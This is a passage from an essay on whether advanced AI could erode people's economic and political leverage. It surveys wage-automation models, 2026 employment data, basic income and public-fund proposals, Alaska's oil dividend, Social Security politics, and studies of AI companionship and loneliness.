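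Drago and Laine also suggest judging whether this is happening by the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If AI companies alone came to supply a share closer to the 30 per cent that Norway gets from oil, or the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia does, governments' incentives would have changed.

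The comparison with oil may be partly misleading, because a government can tax or seize an oil field on its own territory, but the companies that sell AI may be abroad. A country that imported most of its AI could lose the taxes on its workers' wages and collect little from the companies that replaced those workers. Its government would still need its people but would have less money to spend on them. The resource curse applies most fully to the few countries where the AI companies and their data centres are located.

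Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable. They accept that strong democratic institutions protected Norway, but doubt that many other countries could build such institutions in time.

### Why wages might rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to pay as machines become able to do more work. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is reached when machines can do every task too.

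The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. A restaurant with a robot kitchen can serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry. Automation pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, because machines supply everything else in plenty. It also pushes them down by crowding people into fewer tasks, where they compete with one another. Investment in more machinery raises wages, as long as some tasks still need people.

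A simple version of this model, with invented numbers, shows how the effects combine. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of machinery and *L* the amount of labour, which stays at 1. A unit of machinery does as much of an automated task as a unit of labour. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, which makes them fairly strong complements, then while labour is the scarcer input:

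output = 1 ÷ (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*)

Once *a* passes *K*/(*K* + *L*), labour is no longer scarce. People and machines become interchangeable at the margin, output is *K* + *L*, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of machinery.

| Tasks automated | Machinery | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of output | Output if everyone stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
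| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| 100% | 49 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 49 |

With 4 units of machinery, wages more than double as machines take over the first half of the tasks, then fall back to their starting level when people still do a fifth of the tasks. Adding machinery at that stage can raise wages from 1 to 6.25. After full automation, more machinery no longer raises wages, because it doesn't make people scarcer in any task.

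Korinek and Suh simulated four ways automation could proceed. In the first, some tasks always remain too hard for machines, and wages and output keep growing at about the pace of the past century. In the second and third, machines can do every task within 20 years and five years, respectively. The economy then grows roughly ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office work, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up.

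They also calculate that deliberately slowing automation could raise wages a good deal, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output. A country that feared its rivals might be unwilling to accept that loss.

### Pay and leverage can part ways

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about how much people would matter. In this model, AI can do any job given enough computing power, and an employer will pay a person up to the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. For example, if replacing an accountant took £40,000 of computing power a year, an accountant could earn up to £40,000 a year, however rich the economy became.

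Total wages therefore stop growing while output continues to rise with the supply of computing power, so labour's share of output tends to zero. In the last two rows of the table, wages stay at 1 while labour's share falls from 20 to 2 per cent.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to and earn their old wages, so a competitive economy must be able to pay workers as a group at least as much outside the zone. The argument assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone could no longer afford to work as they used to. Korinek and Suh find that such scarce resources can make wages fall further, while Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of these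 resources.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy that uses no computing power, like the first row of the table, and wages in the last row are no lower than in the first. Korinek and Suh describe the fall in wages after they peak between those rows. Workers today already benefit from a great deal of machinery, so Restrepo's result doesn't guarantee that they would keep their present wages. It also covers workers only as a group, so some could lose heavily, especially if a sudden advance in AI wiped out the value of a scarce skill.

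The last column of the table matters most for leverage because it shows how much output would fall if everyone stopped working. With 4 units of machinery, people earn the same whether machines can do 80 per cent of the tasks or all of them. But if everyone stopped working, output would fall to nothing in the first case and by only a fifth in the second, or by a fiftieth if there were 49 units of machinery. Pay doesn't reflect this difference because, in a competitive market, it depends on what an employer would lose if one more person left, while people's collective leverage depends on what would happen if they all left.

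Wages are therefore a poor guide to whether premise 4 is true. Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", but that after AGI nobody would miss our work. A government in such an economy would also raise little by taxing work. With labour's share at 2 per cent, even a 100 per cent tax on wages would collect only 2 per cent of output.

Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay well off. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot even meet their basic needs, which could happen if AI systems outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials. Restrepo's model describes relative disempowerment, and its assumption about scarce resources largely rules out absolute disempowerment.

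### What AI can do, and what employers have replaced

By late 2026, AI can do a great deal of skilled work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the figures and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but the lengths were less certain. A plausible error in the human completion times would change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 27 hours could be as few as 12 or as many as 62.

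Most of these are software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Success half the time is not enough for an employer who cannot easily spot the failures.

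Employers have replaced far fewer people than these abilities might suggest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September 2026. In a large US Census Bureau survey described in Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), about 18 per cent of businesses used AI. Asked how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months, 95.7 per cent reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. The survey was taken in the winter of 2025–26, before the most capable current models existed, and it could not capture firms that had never opened or never grown.

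The clearest change is in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and had not cut basic pay.

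They present this as an early sign rather than proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates the new AI systems, and national surveys show a smaller one. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both findings could be right if graduates who would once have become programmers are taking other jobs.

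Bonin and colleagues used Danish records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023, comparing each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11 per cent further behind trend than other firms had. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment was about 25 per cent below trend, against 7 per cent elsewhere. The overall shortfall came entirely from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, with no effect on wages. These firms employ too few people to affect the national total. They also chose to adopt AI, perhaps as part of a wider plan to stay small, so AI may not have caused all of the difference.

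AI may increase demand for senior staff. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 154 million employment records from 41 countries. When a multinational adopted AI, the share of junior workers in its foreign branches fell, mainly because the branches took on more senior people.

American productivity figures show a larger change. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, reports an analyst's estimate that yearly productivity growth in information, finance and professional services, the industries that use AI most, has risen from 2.2 to 5.0 per cent since 2022. The analyst thinks AI has affected only about 15 per cent of jobs so far. Productivity may have risen because firms employ fewer people, rather than because they produce more. That would still support premise 4, since a firm that can produce the same with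 fewer people needs people less. However, an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The economy as a whole still depends on human work. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labour's share of American output had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and total employment and wages have changed so little since then that the share cannot have fallen far. But some employers seem to need fewer beginners. On Emerson's account, this could also slowly reduce the leverage of experienced staff who keep their jobs, because it is harder to leave for another employer when others are hiring less.

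### Reasons people might stay necessary

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, the United States has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who explain that a job is a bundle of tasks that someone has to do together. Besides reading the scan, a radiologist compares it with the patient's history, decides how urgent it is and signs the report. An ageing population has also kept radiologists in demand by increasing the number of scans.

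If such bottlenecks last, premise 4 is false, and people would have more leverage than ever. In the table, when people still do a fifth of the tasks, a larger stock of machinery raises their share of output from 20 to 50 per cent, and with unlimited machinery their share would approach 100 per cent. Restrepo replies that as the economy grows, the task that holds it back becomes so valuable that someone will use enormous amounts of computing power to automate it. This follows if, as Restrepo assumes, AI can do every task with some finite amount of computing power. I think this assumption now looks more likely to hold for most office work than it did a few years ago, but METR's results on judgement show that it does not hold yet.

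Even lasting bottlenecks might protect only a few people. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. A shrinking group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most people's work loses its value. The superstars could threaten to withdraw their work, but everyone else would have to hope that the superstars would do so for them.

Another objection comes from David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on law. In the same way, people might always have work because AI would be more useful doing something else. Restrepo accepts this but shows that the work might pay poorly. The secretary keeps his job as long as the lawyer's time is scarce, but his pay can't exceed the value of the time he saves her, which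 would be very little if she could copy herself cheaply. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed without making anyone depend on them.

Some customers may prefer a person. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps for people, such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) says that in every standard model, labour's share of income falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough. It asks whether human labour might be a luxury, something people spend a larger part of their income on as they get richer, which could support labour's share.

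Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if AI did the job much better. Few parents would keep a sick child from such an AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well want a human teacher, but someone has to pay for the school, and a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to. Most customers also get their spending money from wages. If it came from the owners of AI instead, a performer or waiter would depend on the tastes of a few rich people. And the economy can do without most such work, so a strike by every live musician would sadden many people but wouldn't bring down a government. Restrepo calls this work supplementary, meaning that growth can continue even if the supply of it never increases.

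The last objection is that this will take a long time. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, while one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. AI systems may need far less computation than a brain for the same job, but replacing billions of workers would still require a huge amount of new hardware and electricity.

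Adoption is already fast by historical standards, though. In Denmark the share of firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, and Chicago Booth Review cites research showing that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. In Restrepo's model, delay would change the path but not the end point. If computing power is the limit, workers have time to move between jobs and total wages rise along the way. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, whole skills can lose their value suddenly. A slow change would also leave employers and governments needing most people for years, when people could still use their leverage to influence the rules.

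## Does income without work strengthen or weaken those who receive it?

If wages stopped supporting most people, governments or AI companies would have to pay them an income instead. Philosophers argued for an unconditional income long before AI became another reason for one, and some thought it would give people more power. Others now fear that it would leave people at the mercy of whoever pays them. Both can be right, because the income could give people more leverage over employers but little over the payer.

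### The power to refuse

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that people are free only if they have the means to do what they might want to do, as well as the legal right. He concluded that a just society would pay everyone the highest income it could sustain, with no means test and no duty to work. Unemployment benefit often stops if the claimant turns down a job, so it does little to help her hold out for better terms. An unconditional income continues whether she refuses the job or takes it, so it also lets her accept work she likes that pays badly.

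Karl Widerquist, an American philosopher, put more weight on the ability to refuse work in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013). Someone who owns no land or capital has to work for somebody who does, because everything she could live on already belongs to someone else. She may be able to choose her employer, but she can't turn them all down. Widerquist argued that a free person needs the power to say no, and that an income large enough to live on would provide it. Most people would probably go on working, but employers would have to offer terms worth accepting.

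Suppose a woman needs £800 a month to live, and the only job available is a night shift paying £900. She dislikes nights so much that she would turn down anything less than £1,000 if she could afford to. She can't, so she takes the job. Now suppose she gets £800 a month whether or not she works. She can now refuse £900, and if the shift is worth £1,500 to the employer, he has good reason to offer her more than £1,000.

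But if a machine can do the shift for £300, the employer will let her go. She still has £800 and can sleep at night, which may be a better life than before. However, the employer now loses nothing if she refuses the shift, and she depends entirely on whoever pays the £800. An unconditional income therefore gives people leverage over employers only while employers need them, as they do now and probably will through many years of partial automation.

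### Depending on the payer

Bryson thinks people are safer when others depend on them. She opposes basic income and would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions, so that more people have money to hire one another.

This alternative has the same limit as the power to refuse. A higher minimum wage helps workers whom employers still need, but it gives an employer with a capable machine another reason to use the machine instead. Bryson also suspects that some of basic income's keenest supporters in technology think most people's efforts are worth little. That may be true of some, but Van Parijs and Widerquist support basic income for different reasons. Bryson's stronger point is that whoever pays a basic income can stop paying it.

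Kulveit and colleagues apply this point to the state. If AI took over most work, the government could tax the owners of AI and support everyone else. People would then rely on the government to correct an economy that no longer needed their work, just as the government was also coming to need them less. Redistribution would move the problem to the state without solving it. The state would also gain economic leverage over its citizens, because they would live on what it paid them.

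Rising prosperity could hide this change. Suppose payments to citizens start at 20 per cent of a country's output and keep pace with prices, while the economy grows by 10 per cent a year in real terms. After 25 years, nobody would be poorer, but the payments would have fallen below 2 per cent of output. They would be very cheap to continue, which is some reassurance. But firms would earn nearly all their revenue from other sources, so they would have little reason to make what citizens wanted or to object if the payments stopped.

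In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think this kind of worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already supports large groups whose work it does not value highly, especially the elderly. They also describe how support could continue even if a small group of rich people owned the machines. Each owner would pay taxes to fund a legal system that would force any of the others to pay, so none would gain by cheating. But the recipients would have no part in enforcing this arrangement, and a shock or a new agreement among the owners could end it.

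### How American pensioners gained influence

Premise 5 is that no other source of influence makes up for lost leverage. Older Americans are the strongest evidence against it. Most do no paid work and many live largely on Social Security, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their benefits.

In the 1950s, when Social Security was small and covered only some older Americans, they took less part in politics than younger adults. By the early 1980s they were more likely than younger people to vote, give money to campaigns and contact officials. Campbell attributes much of this change to the programme in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*. Pensions gave older people more money and free time, and a reason to watch what the government did. They also became a recognisable group that parties and lobbyists could organise, and about half eventually joined AARP, their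 main lobby.

Richer people usually take more part in politics than poorer people, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found the reverse when Social Security was the issue. The poorest two-fifths of older people got more than 80 per cent of their income from the programme, compared with 18 per cent for the richest fifth. In a 1990 survey, poorer pensioners were the most likely to have complained to an official about their payments. High-income pensioners were also less likely than middle-income pensioners to say that Social Security had affected their vote or led them to give to a campaign.

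On this evidence, the people who depended most on the payer were the most active in defending the payment. But only 235 survey respondents aged 65 or over could answer these questions, and apparently only about one in twenty had complained to an official, so the result for complaints rests on very few people.

Pensioners have also won important disputes. In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for people who retired early and to delay a cost-of-living increase. Older people sent Congress a large number of letters, and the proposals soon failed. Two decades later they opposed George W. Bush's plan to put part of Social Security into private accounts, and that plan failed too. But in 1983 Congress delayed the cost-of-living increase by six months and began to tax the benefits of better-off pensioners. It also raised the retirement age for people who were then 45 or younger,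 so some of the largest cuts fell on people who were not yet drawing a pension.

Dependence on the state does not always make people politically active. Campbell's book chapter *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship* contrasts pensioners with people on welfare, who take even less part in politics than their poverty would explain. To get welfare, they have to answer intrusive questions from a caseworker who seems to have a lot of discretion over what they receive. Many conclude that they have little influence over the government. In the 1990s, Congress ended their legal entitlement to support. A universal income with a published rule would be more like Social Security than welfare, which is a good reason to avoid means tests and caseworkers.

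Campbell's work does not separate the possible sources of pensioners' influence, and some of those sources would not survive in an automated economy. Recipients' votes would still give them influence for as long as elections decided who governed, and a universal income, paid to every adult, would have more recipients than Social Security. But politicians court pensioners partly because pensioners are a distinct group who may change their vote over one issue. If everyone received the same payment, people would still be divided over other issues, while a few AI companies with a great deal to lose could easily organise against raising it.

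Past contributions also strengthen people's claim to an income. Franklin Roosevelt said that paying into Social Security gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. The legal right is limited, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that Congress can change benefits regardless of what a worker has paid in. But most people still think pensioners have earned the money. Workers who lost their jobs to AI could make a similar claim after years of paying tax. Their grandchildren would lack that history and need a different argument, perhaps that companies had trained AI on what earlier generations wrote.

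Pensioners also have allies among workers. Many workers would have to support their parents if Congress cut pensions sharply, and they expect to draw a pension themselves one day. They have leverage because employers and the government need them. If hardly anyone worked, people living on an AI-funded income would have far fewer such allies. The rich countries that Trammell and Ho mention support the elderly and disabled, but they still need most of their adults to work, so their example leaves it unclear whether such support would last if hardly anyone did.

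### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend that comes from oil rather than from their work or taxes. Voters amended the state's constitution in 1976 to put part of its oil revenue into a Permanent Fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal dividend from the fund's earnings. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped that residents with a personal stake in the fund would stop politicians from wasting it. For more than three decades they largely did. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and about 83 per cent said no.

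Then the oil price collapsed. In 2016 the state was more than $3 billion short, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A Democratic state senator and two former Republican legislators sued to restore the rest, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. The constitution protects the fund's capital, but the legislature must approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

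The cut was unpopular. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and repay what people had lost. The legislature refused, largely because the money would have had to come from services such as schools, healthcare and the state university. Apart from a large payment in 2022, when oil was expensive, the dividend has mostly stayed between about $1,000 and $1,700. In 2025 it was $1,000, the same as the first dividend in 1982, although prices had more than tripled since then.

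Alaskans had votes, numbers and a strong sense that the dividend was theirs, and they still lost about half of it. The state could instead have brought back the income tax it abolished in 1980, which would have cost high earners most and also taxed the many oil and fishery workers who live in other states. The dividend cut took as much from a child in a poor village as from a millionaire. University of Alaska economists had calculated in 2016 that, of the options they compared, a dividend cut would hurt low-income households most.

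This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument fairly well. High earners can lobby against a tax or move to avoid it, while people who receive a dividend have no payment to withhold. But many Alaskans may have preferred a smaller dividend to worse schools, in which case the legislature was doing what they wanted. Voters seem to have had too little influence to protect the dividend's value but enough to keep it, since no governor has abolished it and candidates still compete over its size.

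### A trial of monthly payments

A thousand dollars a year is too little to let anyone refuse a job. Starting in late 2020, OpenResearch, an American nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. OpenResearch assigned people to the two groups at random, and all were between 21 and 40 at the start.

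Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some gains in well-being faded after the first year.

The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues also looked for signs that recipients in the trial had become choosier about jobs, and found some. Recipients who were out of work took about a month longer to find a job, and recipients in general were slightly more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work. But the jobs they got were no better, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small improvements in quality.

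This result counts against Widerquist's argument, though the trial did not fully test it. Recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, so giving up a secure job was risky. They were also a tiny share of the workers in any town, so employers had no reason to improve terms for them. If every worker could afford to refuse unpleasant jobs, employers would have to raise pay, improve conditions or leave those jobs unfilled.

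OpenResearch's trial could not show what happens when people depend on a payer. OpenResearch had promised the money for a fixed period, did not ask for work in return and had none of a government's power over the recipients, most of whom could still earn a living. A test of dependence would need recipients with no other income and a payer who could cut them off for causing trouble. No ethics committee would approve that, so the evidence has to come from real programmes such as Social Security and Alaska's dividend.

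### Who could take the income away

Some forms of income also leave recipients more dependent on the payer than others. Alaska's dividend needs approval every year, so politicians can cut it just by approving less. Social Security is a legal entitlement that continues until Congress changes the law, so politicians who want to cut it have to vote for the cut in public and take the blame.

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, companies and other assets that would produce most income. People who receive only cash can influence companies by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. If a public fund owns shares, the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company moves. If citizens own shares personally, they can cast those shareholder votes and collect the dividends themselves.

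| Form of income | Who could stop it | What would make that costly | Vote over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual transfer | The legislature, in any budget | Anger at the next election | None |
| Legal entitlement | The legislature, by changing the law | An open vote, and court cases if officials break the existing law | None |
| Public fund | The legislature, by spending the returns on something else | Anger at the next election, and any constitutional protection | Held by the state |
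| Personal shares in AI companies | The state, by seizing or taxing them; the company, by paying no dividend | Court cases and alarm among other investors | Held by the citizen, if the shares carry votes |
| Free services or computing | Whoever runs the service | Complaints, and the loss of users who can go elsewhere | None |

People who own shares still depend on the state, because they rely on its courts. But if citizens held the same ordinary shares as billionaires and foreign investors, a government could not easily confiscate the citizens' shares without frightening investors whose money it still wanted. A special class of shares for citizens would have much less of this protection, since the government could cancel those shares and leave everyone else's alone. Ownership would also help people in countries that import their AI, because they would receive dividends from a foreign company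 even if their own government could not tax its profits.

People, especially poor people, may also sell their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and managers and wealthy investors gained much of the control. A government could forbid sales, but it would then be deciding what people could do with their property.

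Trammell and Ho ask why the state should give people shares instead of cash they could invest themselves. They suggest that people used to living on wages might save too little, and that wide ownership would protect everyone by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics. A large public fund might also invest more cheaply than individuals and use its votes more effectively than millions of small shareholders, but citizens would then depend on whoever ran the fund.

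*The Intelligence Curse* warns against trusting "any arrangement where you have no power". Trammell and Ho's most extreme option is meant to address that concern by having each citizen own some valuable equipment with a switch that could shut it down. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous for critical infrastructure. But an owner with such a switch could, like a striking worker today, withhold something other people need.

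Giving people free computing power might have a similar effect. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to computing power, so people who controlled some of it would have something valuable to bargain with. An allowance on a company's machines would give them much less leverage if the company could suspend their accounts.

Changing the tax that pays for the income would not make the government need most citizens as it needs taxpayers now. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that governments could rely mainly on taxing consumption as AI displaces workers. But a government that pays someone £100 and collects £20 when she spends it would still save £80 by not paying her. Korinek and Lockwood also find that if AI systems later absorbed a growing share of resources themselves, taxing human consumption might not raise enough, and governments would have to tax the systems directly. The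 best rate would then depend on how much people value the future, because taking more now would leave less to grow.

### The proposals of 2026

In an April post on X, Elon Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" to deal with unemployment caused by AI (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). He argued in June that AI and robots could raise productivity enough to prevent inflation, according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026).

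Musk repeated the prediction of a universal high income at the White House on 29 September and added that everyone could have better medical care than he gets now. A reporter called out that people without jobs would not get it. Musk answered that jobs had always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

He has also said that there will be "no need to save money". That seems like bad advice for anyone who would live on these payments. Savings would help a recipient get through a year when the government cut the payments, and would make it easier to refuse any conditions it attached.

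*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income.

Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the podcaster Theo Von that he used to be excited about basic income but would now prefer "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". According to Knight, Altman said in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and advocated public wealth funds or "universal basic compute".

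OpenAI published its own proposals in April. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", but this wording does not guarantee payments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

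A more specific proposal emerged in July. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to a public fund. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion, so its 5 per cent would be worth about $42.5 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. At a 5 per cent return, that would pay each person about $6 a year. Other companies would add to this, but OpenAI would have to become about a hundred times more valuable for its own contribution to pay each person $600 a year.

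Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of OpenAI, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). That stake would be worth about $1,250 per American at the $850bn valuation. The size of the stake matters even more for control, because the other shareholders could easily outvote a 5 per cent stake, while a voting stake of half could block most decisions. President Trump has shown interest in a public stake, and his administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. In June, however, there was still no legal mechanism for giving Americans equity in the AI companies.

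Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), a Persian-language report, traces Altman's idea for a fund to Alaska's dividend. Alaska's constitution protects the state fund's capital but not the dividend. A national fund could easily have the same weakness, since a future Congress could keep the capital and spend the returns on something else. A national fund could protect both, but Americans would probably have to insist on that when Congress set it up, while companies and the government still needed their work.

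## What happens to ties between people when AI supplies care?

People living on an income from AI would still need someone to nurse them when they were ill and keep them company. If AI did that too, they would have less reason to stay on good terms with relatives and neighbours. Pensions and public services tested premise 1 only partly, because they mostly replaced money, housing and nursing, while relatives went on visiting, running errands and filling in forms. In late 2026, AI is still poor at nursing but good at conversation and paperwork, so it may replace the kinds of help that families have kept giving.

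### What machines can do in 2026

Machines have made the least progress with physical care, such as lifting, washing and feeding. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes and could injure a frail person by falling over, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). At a competition near Beijing, a two-armed robot that can carry up to 90 kilograms lifted a person from a bed into a chair, but it is still a prototype (Beijing Daily, 2026). A Japanese startup and a company that runs homes for older people have been experimenting since July, with the aim of having humanoids assist the staff, according to a press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

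Supervision is easier to automate. A sensor can warn staff that a resident has got out of bed or fallen, and *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that such devices were already the most common robots in Japanese nursing homes in 2017. A few private homes have something similar. Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old American with dementia, has a wheeled robot called Robbie that reminds him to eat lunch and drink water and leads him through exercises. His wife Brenda, who looks after him from a motorised wheelchair, asked a university for help because the couple could not find enough home aides. Robbie does a little of the work they could not find an aide to do.

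Chatbots can give anyone with a phone practical help that people might once have asked a son or a neighbour for, such as explaining a letter from the hospital or drafting a reply to the landlord. In February 2026, 20 per cent of American adults used them for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

Some nursing homes use robots for company. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a home in Shenzhen where residents play Chinese chess with one robot while another leads tai chi. But people who want company from AI mostly get it from general chatbots. Pew found that 10 per cent of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship. One in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support this way. A poll reported by Newsday gives a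 higher figure, 27 per cent, partly because it also counted entertainment and relationship advice.

The people most likely to need care use chatbots least. Most Americans aged 50 and over do not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center. According to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Research Explores AI Awareness and Usage Among Older Adults* (2026), eight in ten of this age group have used AI in some form, and about two-thirds worry that it could reduce meaningful contact between people.

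### Loneliness and time with people

AI companionship could make people less lonely but also lead them to see fewer people. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel less lonely and stop going to the club where friends used to ask for his help with their cars. Even if he is happier, he will probably have less leverage, because people he never sees are unlikely to rely on him.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a project of MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less at the end of the month. But we can't tell whether the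 chatbot caused either change, because everyone used it and the time of year or something else could have caused both.

Participants who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more, although newspapers often report the result as harm from heavy use. The random assignment supports a narrower result, that people assigned to have personal conversations ended up very slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything.

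In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who were used to it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and other practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other.

The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person, an effect nearly twice as large. On average, they did not spend significantly more time socialising in the statistical sense, though the gap between the groups grew over the two weeks. They worked about as much as before, and their mood did not clearly change.

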